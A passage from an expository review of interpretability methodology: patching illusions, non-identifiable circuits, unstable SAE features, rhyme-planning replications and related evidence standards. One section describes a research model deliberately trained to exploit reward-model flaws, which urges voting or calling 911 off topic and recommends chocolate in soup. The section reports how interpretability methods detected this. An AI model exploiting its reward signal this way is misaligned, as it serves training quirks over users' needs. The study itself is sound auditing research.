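Patching one direction had a large effect, but patching the whole layer that contains it slightly helped the model. The learned direction worked more than three times as well with its disconnected part as without it. This could happen only if the disconnected part varied with the order of the names, so that part carried information that a probe could read but the model could not use.

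Researchers can use these comparisons as routine checks, either patching the whole component or removing the disconnected part of a direction to see whether the effect survives. Not every learned direction fails. Makelov and colleagues also trained one just after layer 8, in the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Patching it reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to reverse the model's preference on average, and further experiments convinced them that it carried the order of the names.

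The illusion may also explain the puzzling results on fact editing. Makelov and colleagues show that patching a single direction is roughly equivalent to the small weight changes used to edit facts. An edit could therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the edited weights stored the fact.

### The critics' reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They also argue that the illusions seen in practice are artifacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. They still credit the examples with moving the field forward. Atticus Geiger also co-wrote the 2024 version of Makelov and colleagues' paper.

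The three-unit network partly supports the objection about the definition. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the roles of its units are artificial, because describing the same hidden layer with rotated axes can turn the "illusory" direction into the one that carries the signal. They reply that in GPT-2 small such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

The GPT-2 result could also be explained by the MLP containing two directions that both carry the order of the names and normally cancel out. Patching one of them would then reveal something real. Makelov and colleagues find this unlikely, because their results suggest that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would need such a pair. This is an argument from plausibility, and the patching results alone can't rule out this explanation.

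Later work supports the critics' suspicion about training. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, asked why a learned part of a network's state often has a larger effect than the whole state. On CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that locate concepts, the typical score for DAS is two to three times that of patching everything. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of separate (orthogonal) parts add up:

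effect of the whole ≈ effect of the learned part + effect of the rest

A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a learned direction for the sentiment of film reviews moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input, so the rest of the state must have moved it back by about twice the effect of replacing the input. If the approximation also holds for the MLP in GPT-2 small, the rest of that layer moved the output back by about 55 percentage points (46.7 + 8).

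The usual training objective for DAS keeps rewarding larger effects, so it favours these directions. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. This partly supports Wu and colleagues, since changing the objective changed the result. But the standard objective can still mislead researchers who use it. DAS even produced effects at places in the network where patching the whole state had no significant effect.

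Patching the whole state is a good reference because it involves no training, but patching it at a single word can miss part of the effect. In the film-review task, the two sentences differed in an adjective and a verb. Patching the state at either word alone had about half the effect of patching the whole layer, because the model could still use the other word.

### Validation and identification

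A dormant pathway can fool a patching experiment because the experiment relies on an assumption that researchers seldom state. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that this is a general problem. A *validation* metric describes what changed when someone intervened. *Identification* requires a reason why that change points to the proposed mechanism and not to something else. Different methods need different assumptions:

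| Method | Typical evidence | An assumption it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The output changes | The patch doesn't activate a dormant or parallel pathway |
| Steering with SAE features | Behaviour changes with the feature | The autoencoder found the model's own units |
| DAS | The output follows the swapped variable | The search found a real correspondence, not one that training created |
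| Probing with ablation | Removing a neuron has an effect, or none | The information is in one place, and the ablation removed all of it |

Lin and Liu take their remedy from economics, where researchers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. They want interpretability papers to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions in a numbered section, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. For the indirect-object circuit, one assumption would be that the 26 heads include every pathway the model uses for the task.

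Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become a formality. Stating an assumption doesn't make it true, but it gives other researchers something specific to test. The proposal applies only to papers that make causal claims, so it doesn't affect descriptive work.

One person examined the main text of ten well-known papers and found no section devoted to identification assumptions, though six papers discussed some of them. Five of the ten used a validation metric in place of a statement of assumptions, and three more did this partly. Two other people then assessed 30 papers and also found no dedicated sections.

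The raters of the 30 papers saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the year and venue, so they couldn't have found a section on assumptions in the body of a paper. The evidence that such sections are missing therefore comes almost entirely from the ten papers, which Lin and Liu chose deliberately and which can't represent the field. Requiring a dedicated section is also a strict test, since more than half of the ten discussed their assumptions somewhere.

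The two raters agreed on how much a paper disclosed for only 57% of the 30 papers, with a kappa of 0.26. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but it could equally mean that the rating rules were unclear or that an abstract contains too little to judge. Either 19 or 26 papers substituted a validation metric, depending on how the team settled disagreements.

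Lin and Liu also get some facts wrong. They write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 heads, although the circuit has 26, and that Bricken and colleagues studied GPT-2, although their model was a one-layer transformer. These mistakes make the coding of individual papers harder to trust. But the argument doesn't depend on the counts, as Lin and Liu say, and the GPT-2 illusion is a better reason to accept it than either audit.

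### Rating the language of causal claims

Joshi and colleagues examined whether papers are worded more strongly than their methods justify. They took 186 claims from 50 papers and rated each claim, and the method behind it, on their ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual. Probing counts as association and patching as intervention. Phrases such as "encodes", "computes" and "*the* circuit" count as counterfactual claims, because a reader could take them to mean that the mechanism is necessary or unique.

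In 53.5% of the claims, the wording was at a higher level than the method. Most of these were one level too high, typically because the paper described a patching result as "the circuit". Another 12.4% of all claims were two levels too high, as when a paper used a probe and concluded that the model "encodes" something. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers, so lack of space doesn't explain the pattern.

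Language models did most of the rating. Claude Opus 4.5 read the papers, picked out the claims and rated them under human supervision. Seven models, including Opus 4.5 again, then rated the same claims with a fixed prompt. The share of claims they rated as overclaiming ranged from 34% to 66%, with Opus 4.5 at 42% this time. Agreement on the level of a claim's wording was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the 0.6 the researchers had set in advance. The models were also trained on much of the same literature, so they could make the same mistake about what a word implies. People checked 43 of the claims against the original papers and corrected 16% of them, mostly for errors about where in the paper a claim appeared.

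The rate therefore depends heavily on the rater and the rules. When the researchers stopped counting gaps that rested only on conventional verbs or the word "the", the rate fell to 47.0%. Hedges also didn't affect the level, so "may encode" was rated the same as "encodes". The paper is inconsistent about "encodes", because its checklist for authors classes "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. By that standard, many of the two-level gaps would disappear.

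The rate measures how often a reader could take away too strong a claim, and Joshi and colleagues warn against citing it as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. One study in their sample claimed to have "fully" reverse-engineered an algorithm, which its methods could not establish, but several groups independently replicated its findings. For a single paper, it is more useful to replace the ambiguous verb with what the researchers did, such as "a probe predicts refusal from layer 12" or "patching this head changes the answer".

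## Whether the evidence picks out one explanation

A researcher can truthfully report that a circuit reproduces a model's answers even if a quite different circuit would reproduce them just as well. *Identifiability* means that the available evidence fits only one of the explanations being considered. The term comes from statistics, where it describes whether data can determine a model's parameters. If all you know about two numbers is that they add up to 10, you can't identify either of them, and measuring the sum more precisely won't help.

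Méloux and colleagues list non-identifiability as one of four ways an explanation can fail, and trace it to two causes. One is *underspecification*, which means that many descriptions fit the same observations. It mainly affects methods that don't intervene on the network, such as probes, saliency maps and sparse autoencoders. For example, researchers have altered images so that a network's output stayed the same while the saliency map changed arbitrarily. The usual remedy is to limit the candidate explanations, for example by allowing only very simple probes.

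*Overdetermination* means that several pathways in the network are each enough to produce the behaviour. It mainly affects causal methods, including ablation and circuit discovery. The remedy is to test the network in more ways, usually with more targeted interventions.

Méloux and colleagues use a simple network to show that more than one explanation can fit the same evidence. The network receives a 0 or a 1. Two units, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only A, only B, or both gives the right output for every input. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the only complete description, which includes both units, and leaves a tie between A and B.

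Interventions can distinguish between these explanations. If a researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. The same test on B rules out the circuit with only A. These tests were easy to choose because Méloux and colleagues had designed the network and knew where to intervene. In a large network, a redundant pathway may work only on certain inputs, and researchers don't know in advance which intervention will reveal it.

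### Every explanation of a tiny network

To find out how often several explanations fit the evidence equally well, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*) trained networks small enough for a computer to check every possible circuit. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed *exclusive or* (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

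A network can compute XOR in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Or it could check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true. An explanation therefore has to state which intermediate steps the network uses and which neurons carry them out.

Some researchers find a circuit and then interpret it, while others start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. The team tried both approaches:

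- Starting from circuits, they found 85 that gave every answer correctly on their own. Each had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, or 45,543 in total.
- Starting from algorithms, they tested only two candidates. They looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithm's intermediate steps under every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

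These explanations all scored perfectly on the field's tests, but most were incompatible with one another because they described different algorithms or placed the same algorithm in different neurons.

The team then repeated the search on many networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit-based explanation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

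These counts may exaggerate the problem for larger models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. The counts also treat circuits that differ by a single connection as separate explanations. A language model receives far more varied inputs, which could rule out many candidates, but it also has far more possible circuits. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that language models may behave differently, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show that it does.

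### Sparse autoencoders with another seed or size

Researchers can't list every explanation of a language model, but they can rerun a method to see whether the result changes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. The training runs differed only in the random seed, which determines an SAE's starting weights.

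Paulo and Belrose matched the features of two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) one to one, choosing the pairs that maximized the total similarity between their directions. They did this separately for encoder and decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case (an angle of up to about 46 degrees). Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared. When they trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight. In much larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% of features were shared.

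Many features without a match in the other SAE still seemed meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 in a detection test. The closest feature in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher who had used the other seed might never have reported the Supreme Court feature.

Changing an SAE's size also changes its features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) explains why with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, one for each colour and shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training rewards having few active features, so it favours a "blue square" feature even if the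 network represents colour and shape separately.

Leask and colleagues found similar combinations in GPT-2 small by training a second SAE on the first one's feature directions. A feature for "Einstein" broke down into features including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Larger SAEs also had features with no counterpart in smaller ones, and adding these to a smaller SAE generally improved its reconstructions. So the small SAEs were missing information, and the large ones contained features that weren't basic units. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that best suits their task.

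Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more stability. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. For each feature in one SAE, they calculated

reappearance rate = number of other SAEs with a similar feature / 95

where "similar" again meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of the features were stable, with a rate of at least 95%, and about 10% were unstable, with a rate of at most 5%. Removing stable features harmed the SAE's reconstructions and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features often responded to word fragments or punctuation.

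Although individual unstable features rarely reappeared, together they covered nearly the same *subspace* (the set of all combinations of their directions) in each SAE. Similarly, you can describe any position on a map using north and east, or using northeast and northwest, even though the two pairs have no direction in common. A claim about a subspace may therefore hold when an SAE is retrained with a new random seed, even if a claim about one direction doesn't.

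Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial activations built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 with almost every seed, while the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that a shared subspace can cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in real models. The GPT-2 result is also less specific than it sounds, because the subspace has an effective dimension of about 60% of the total, and even two unrelated subspaces of that size would overlap substantially.

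Retraining with new seeds can expose features that only look meaningful. In a repeat of the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, a far smaller share of features was stable across seeds, even though automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report stability across seeds along with reconstruction quality.

A stable feature isn't necessarily one of the network's own units, though. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, an older type of SAE that uses the L1 penalty had 81% stable features but reconstructed the activations less accurately, so stability depends partly on the tool. A tool can also produce the same artefact every time, as chemical fixation did with mesosomes. If SAE training favours a "blue square" feature, it may do so with every seed.

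### Thousands of analyses of one task

The random seed is only one of many choices in an analysis. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) considers two competent analysts who study the same model with the same tool but choose different, reasonable settings. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document how their high-risk AI systems work, and a circuit would be poor documentation if another analyst would have reported an incompatible one.

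Mahale registered the plan in advance and used GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task. The analyses varied in seven ways:

- the objective used to search for circuits;
- the method of ablation;
- the altered sentences that supplied replacement activations;
- the metric used to evaluate circuits;
- the threshold that determined a circuit's size;
- the wording of the prompts;
- the random seed, which selected the sentences.

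Every option came from a published implementation. One search objective crashed, leaving 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of its main location (early, middle or late layers) and its size (small, medium or large).

Mahale then calculated the *flip rate*, the probability that two randomly chosen analyses give different statements:

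*F* = 1 − Σ *n*(*c*) × (*n*(*c*) − 1) / (*N* × (*N* − 1))

Here *N* is the number of analyses and *n*(*c*) is the number that gave statement *c*. Suppose five out of ten analysts report "early layers", three report "late layers" and two report "middle layers". There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to pick one analyst and then another. The two agree in 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28 of these, so the flip rate is 1 − 28/90, or about 69%. If nine analysts agreed and one didn't, the flip rate would be 20%, the threshold Mahale set in advance for calling the statements unstable.

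The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the analyses, described a large circuit mainly in the early layers. The next most common, from 28.5%, described a small circuit mainly in the late layers. Mahale calls these contradictory, but a small circuit near the output could be part of a large circuit that lies mostly in earlier layers. Differences in size also help explain why the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined connections. A circuit of 10 connections that lies entirely inside a circuit of 10,000 shares only 0.1% by this measure.

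Mahale recognises that size distorts the comparison and reports several controls:

| Analyses compared | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All analyses | 73.2% |
| Analyses with the same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| All analyses, with statements about layers only | 57.3% |
| Circuits of the same size, with statements about layers only | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size, with statements about layers only | 38.2% |

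Fixing the evaluation metric reduced disagreement more than fixing any of the other six choices, but most of the disagreement remained. With circuit size fixed, 27.1% of circuit pairs still disagreed about something as basic as which part of the model was most involved. The rate for random circuits was higher, at 38.2%, so the searches did find some information about the model.

The quality of the circuits is a more serious problem for the headline figure. About a third of them contained only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and the smallest circuits gave the right answer only about 51% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing between the two names. A careful analyst would probably have rejected such a circuit. More than half of the circuits also came from a single evaluation metric, because most circuits failed under the other metrics. However, circuits with 5,000 or more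 connections always led to the same statement, which lowered the flip rate.

The 73.2% figure is good evidence that a circuit reported from one set of settings may reflect those settings as much as the model. It doesn't estimate how often interpretability findings in general would change, because the single-author study covers one model and one task. Mahale had registered a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

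### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

If different circuits carry out the same computation, it may not matter which one an analyst reports. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task. The input contains a sequence such as "A B C D", then some unrelated words, then "A B C", and the model should predict "D". They used words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and a mixture of the bands. For each of the five conditions, they ran an automatic circuit search three times in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

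The circuits differed between word-frequency bands, and those for rarer words were larger. But connections that the search had selected for only one band also improved performance on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within a single band also produced different circuits. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits instead of finding a unique one. The differences in connections are therefore weak evidence that the models use a special mechanism for rare words.

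As a positive control, they also trained small transformers to follow two different rules and confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components. The same tests detected the difference, so the method can find separate mechanisms. It could still have missed very small differences between the frequency bands, or differences at particular word positions or inside a single component.

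Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of evaluating circuits can hide these differences. Researchers often keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. This raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A high score from this method is therefore weak evidence that the search selected the right connections.

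Mahale anticipated the objection that the circuits might be interchangeable, and checked whether pairs of them answered the same sentences correctly. They agreed on about 60% of sentences, but their kappa was only 0.015, meaning their agreement was barely better than chance. This shows that the circuits as a whole were not interchangeable, but many of them could barely do the task. Larger circuits reached 95% accuracy and agreed on 92% of sentences. Their kappa was still below 0.05 because they made their few mistakes on different sentences, which may not mean they used different mechanisms.

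The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and chose settings that gave mostly accurate circuits, while Mahale varied the method and kept many inaccurate ones. Circuits with different connections may still use the same mechanism, but researchers can't assume that they do. Makou and colleagues cite another study in which models produced similar repetitive text through different internal computations. To find out whether two circuits use the same mechanism, a researcher can test each one on the inputs used to find the other.

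### Higher-level descriptions and sets of explanations

A description of a circuit's algorithm may be more stable than a list of its parts. Hu and colleagues cite work by Tigges and colleagues, who followed several circuits, including the one for the indirect-object task, through training and across model sizes. The algorithms stayed fairly consistent even when the heads that carried them out changed.

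However, a higher-level description isn't always safer. When Nainani and colleagues tested the circuit in GPT-2 small on new kinds of sentences, the list of heads held up better than the three-step algorithm. In the XOR network, both algorithms tested matched the network perfectly, so the algorithm was no more identifiable than the neurons. A description can also be stable because it contains very little information. Any model that does the indirect-object task must find the name that occurs only once, so a description limited to this just restates the behaviour.

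Researchers can also report every explanation that fits, as Méloux and colleagues recommend in their paper on dead salmon. For the network with two copying units, a researcher who had not yet intervened would report that either unit is enough. But a list of 45,543 explanations would be impossible to make sense of, and nobody can produce a complete list for a language model. Reporting what the explanations have in common is more practical. Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping only the connections that most runs select. Mahale suggests reporting what share of reasonable analyses support the most common statement. Both suggestions depend on which analyses the researcher runs, and neither can correct a flaw that all the analyses share.

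Méloux and colleagues also suggest that science may be able to accept several explanations of the same thing. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but make identical predictions. Having several explanations may be acceptable to someone who only wants to predict a network's output. But someone who plans to edit particular neurons needs to know which steps those neurons carry out, and the explanations of the XOR network disagree about this.

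### What non-uniqueness does to the five kinds of claim

When several explanations fit the evidence, the claim that a pattern exists is the least affected. The curves in InceptionV1's weights are there even if someone could describe the network differently. But if the pattern is a feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the researcher should attribute it to that SAE until she has found it in SAEs trained with other seeds.

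A label can also be accurate even if the activations could be divided into different units. The Supreme Court feature responded to those citations, even though the other SAE lacked it. But a count of the model's legal features would depend on the SAE's seed and size.

The causal effect of a precisely specified intervention is identifiable, because anyone who makes the same change on the same inputs should get the same result. But that result doesn't establish that the behaviour happens in the altered component, since another pathway might also be enough to produce it.

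Claims about mechanisms are affected most when the evidence fits more than one explanation. A researcher who finds a circuit that reproduces a behaviour can call it *a* circuit for that behaviour, but to call it *the* circuit she needs evidence against the alternatives, such as the result of an intervention that would have turned out differently if another circuit were responsible.

Non-uniqueness also makes it harder to tell whether a finding generalises. Suppose a researcher finds a feature in one model but not in a second. The missing feature is weak evidence that the models differ, because in Paulo and Belrose's experiment more than half of the features in one SAE had no match in another SAE trained on the same model. She would need to train several SAEs on each model with different seeds and check whether the features differ more between models than between seeds.

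## Prediction, replication and practical use as tests

A researcher who can't rule out every rival explanation can still test her description. If it is right, it should predict the results of new experiments, and other people who repeat the work should find the same thing. The description might also help someone build a better model.

How strongly a success supports the description depends on how likely that success would be if the description were wrong:

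new odds = old odds × (chance of success if right / chance of success if wrong)

Suppose a researcher thinks a feature's label has a 50% chance of being right, and steering with the feature changes the model's behaviour as she predicted from the label. If such predictions succeed for 90% of correct labels and 60% of incorrect ones, her confidence should rise to 60%. A more specific prediction, such as the one word at which an intervention will work, might succeed for only 5% of incorrect labels. If it still succeeds for 90% of correct ones, a success should raise her confidence from 50% to about 95%. These percentages are invented, and researchers rarely know the real ones.

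### Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised, as the researchers expected, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word, or it could have chosen "rabbit" first and written a line that led up to it.

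The researchers used a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT), a relative of the sparse autoencoder that replaces a model's MLP layers and computes their outputs from candidate features. This one had 30 million features. They then drew an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how features influenced one another on a single prompt. It showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline token between the two lines.

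The team tested this by suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injecting a feature for "green", at one token at a time. The last word changed only when they intervened at the newline. When they suppressed "rabbit" and let the model write the whole line again, it produced a different line that led naturally to "habit". They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. With only 25 poems, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 50% to almost 90%.

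The suppression experiment is the best evidence that the model normally plans, because it removed something the model had produced itself. The 70% figure shows that the injected features can determine the ending, but this could be true even if the model never used them without intervention. The finding is also more credible because the researchers had expected the opposite, and because they fixed their labels and feature groups before measuring the effects of the interventions. But they did not preregister their hypotheses or run a blinded comparison.

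Lindsey and colleagues report that they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, either because the CLT missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those successes. Their interventions hold activations in earlier layers at fixed values, which guarantees some agreement with the graph, so the researchers put most weight on changes in what the model writes. The evidence supports the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often.

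### Looking for the same plan in open models

Nobody outside Anthropic can exactly repeat the rhyme-planning experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the model is proprietary. Researchers have therefore looked for rhyme planning in open models. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the studies use different criteria for what counts as a plan.

For a model to count as planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), its internal representation of a future word must cause it to produce both that word and earlier words that lead up to it. Decoding the future word with a probe isn't enough, because a probe could probably predict several numbers ahead in a sequence such as 0, 2, 4, 6, which a model can write without planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes positions where a probe can read the coming rhyme from positions where replacing the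 activations changes the rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen found simple planning in the Qwen-3 family of models. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" rather than "a" before it reaches "accountant". Ablating the features for "accountant" made the models less likely to choose "an" correctly. When writing rhyming couplets, however, the models often identified a rhyme early but seldom planned far ahead, and even the large ones did not shape the line to fit the rhyme.

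Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, used a simpler method and reached a more positive conclusion, calling implicit planning "a universal mechanism". They averaged a model's activations at the end of first lines that rhymed with "pain", did the same for lines that rhymed with "sick", and used the difference between the two averages as a steering vector. Adding it at a single token changed the rhyme in all 23 models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion weights.

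This steering result could also occur without planning. The vector worked in every model when the researchers added it at the last word of the first line, where it may simply change which sound the model has to match. A model that improvised its rhymes would then also end the second line on the new sound. Maar and colleagues' other test is harder to explain without planning. They deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then asked the model to fill in that word. In every model, the replacement came from the original rhyme family more often than chance, so the rest of the line must already have made a word from that family more likely.

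The two studies may therefore be compatible. A model could keep a sound such as "-ight" available from the start and let it influence the line without having chosen a particular word. The position also varies between models. Steering at the newline, where Lindsey and colleagues found the plan, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The smaller Gemma 2 2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports no evidence that it had planned the rhyme.

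### An intervention that works without the described mechanism

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) repeated the suppress-and-inject experiment on four small open models, using six open CLTs in seven combinations of model, CLT and rhyme. In every combination, the intervention worked at exactly one position, as it had in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But that position was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyme word, and intervening at the newline had no effect. The injected word reached a substantial probability in only two combinations (0.48 and 0.85).

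A graph of these results would look much like Anthropic's, with a single spike, but the spike's location is not evidence of planning because it has a simpler explanation. A feature that promotes a word has the most influence just before the model produces the next word. Randomly chosen features also had their largest effects there, although in the two successful combinations their effects were far weaker than the rhyme features'.

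Jacopin also steered at the newline while the models wrote the whole line. In one set of 720 samples, the injected word became the *first* word of the line 703 times and left the rhyme unchanged. The features strongly affected the next word but did not affect the plan they were supposed to represent.

He describes his result as "a boundary condition rather than a refutation", which seems right. His models had at most 2.6 billion weights, and he had to choose features by the words they promote, so he could have missed a plan stored in other features. To check this without choosing features, he replaced the newline's entire state, at every layer, with its state from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. This is good evidence that these small models don't keep a usable plan at the newline, but little evidence about much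 larger models.

### Thresholds set before the analysis

A prediction is easier to judge if the researcher states beforehand how accurate it has to be. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) set four thresholds for explaining a small transformer trained to track nested brackets. A claim that misses a threshold has failed in a specific way, and the researcher can't quietly replace it with a weaker claim.

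| What McCann compared | Threshold | Result in the network he described |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the description and the network | Divergence below 0.0001 | Missed, at 1.74 times the threshold |
| Their weights | Mean squared error below 0.001 | Passed by construction |
| Predicted and measured effects of patching | Correlation above 0.99 | Passed, but the test was circular |
| Predicted and measured effects of ablation | Correlation above 0.99 | Passed, but the test was circular |

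McCann himself points out that three of the four tests could hardly fail. His description consisted of the network's own weights, simplified and annotated, so comparing the two sets of weights was pointless. For the patching and ablation tests, he first planned to predict each effect from a gradient. In five networks, the correlations between those predictions and the measured patching effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. He then switched to integrated gradients, which mathematically must equal the measured effect apart from small numerical errors.

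The thresholds stayed the same, but the new prediction method made success almost certain. Researchers therefore have to fix both the threshold and the procedure in advance, and choose a procedure that a wrong description would probably fail.

The same thresholds were more informative when McCann applied his description to networks trained from other random seeds. The correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69, a clear failure that led him to propose that the networks perform the same computation in rotated coordinates. The near miss on outputs is also informative, mainly because he reported its size, since a description that misses a very strict threshold by a factor of 1.74 may still be a good approximation.

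### Models with a planted secret

Researchers can also test a method on a model whose hidden behavior they already know. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that had learned to exploit the flaws of *reward models*, which score a language model's responses during training. Its training taught it that these flaws included favoring recipes that contain chocolate and responses that tell people to vote.

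In one conversation, the model listed good law schools and then abruptly changed the subject. It told the user to call 911 in 42% of 50 continuations and encouraged voting in 56%. When the researchers inhibited features related to reward-model flaws, these rates fell to 6% and 0%. The features were active in every conversation with a user, even when none of the flaws was relevant, which the team had not expected.

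Another example shows that knowing the model's secret doesn't reveal the mechanism behind a particular answer. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". The attribution graph showed that most of the effect came from features for ordinary cooking, apparently because training had linked recipes with chocolate directly. Features for reward-model flaws contributed only weakly. Suppressing those features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so someone who had run only that intervention could easily have overestimated their role.

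A success of this kind shows that a method can detect a secret when the researchers know what they are looking for. It would be more convincing if they didn't know the secret, because they would then also have to recognise it among many irrelevant features. The test of activation oracles on secret words came closer to this, and most of the oracle's answers were wrong. Even a blind success may not generalise to behaviours that arise naturally, since deliberately trained ones could be unusually easy to find. A planted secret is also a positive control, so failing to find it shows that the method missed something, whereas finding nothing in an ordinary model could mean either that the method failed or that there was nothing to find. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding nothing would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

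### Repeating a method where the mechanism is known

Replication can mean running the same code again, applying the same method to a new case, or testing the same claim with a different method. Each can expose different mistakes.

For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire trained their own cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on GPT-2 small. They chose a task that others had already partly explained. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should complete the second date with a number above 11. Michael Hanna and colleagues had already found MLP neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones.

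The CLT did find relevant features. Several of the most influential were active just before large numbers in ordinary text and promoted later years in the task. The team also found an unexpected feature that promoted even numbers after odd ones. In ordinary text, this feature was active before the second half of contrasting pairs such as "pros and cons".

Other results conflicted with the known mechanism. One leading feature mainly promoted years above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 as the end year of a war that began in 1790. Another affected the output only when the starting year was 11, although its top examples included many other numbers. A third promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Goodfire's researchers could not explain why some features' examples did not match their measured effects. They suggest that measuring each feature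 in isolation may ignore how features interact.

The researchers describe the results as a validation of the CLT's ability to find interesting structure. That is fair, but the results don't validate the CLT's account of how the model does the task. The researchers selected the features from a single prompt, picked out the clearest or most interesting ones by hand, and relied on attribution and examples instead of interventions. The mismatches are also hard to interpret. The CLT might have divided one mechanism into many narrow pieces, or the earlier description of the mechanism might be incomplete, which would make it less useful as a positive control.

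### Running the code behind the paper

Peer reviewers usually read a paper without running its code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that reads the paper and runs the code. They tested it on 30 pieces of interpretability research: 10 written by people, 10 attempts by AI agents to replicate published work, and 10 answers by AI agents to open questions.

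The evaluating agent checked whether the claims matched the evidence, whether the code reproduced the results and whether the findings generalised. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one failure of coherence. The problems varied widely in importance:

| Subject | Produced by | Problem |
|---|---|---|
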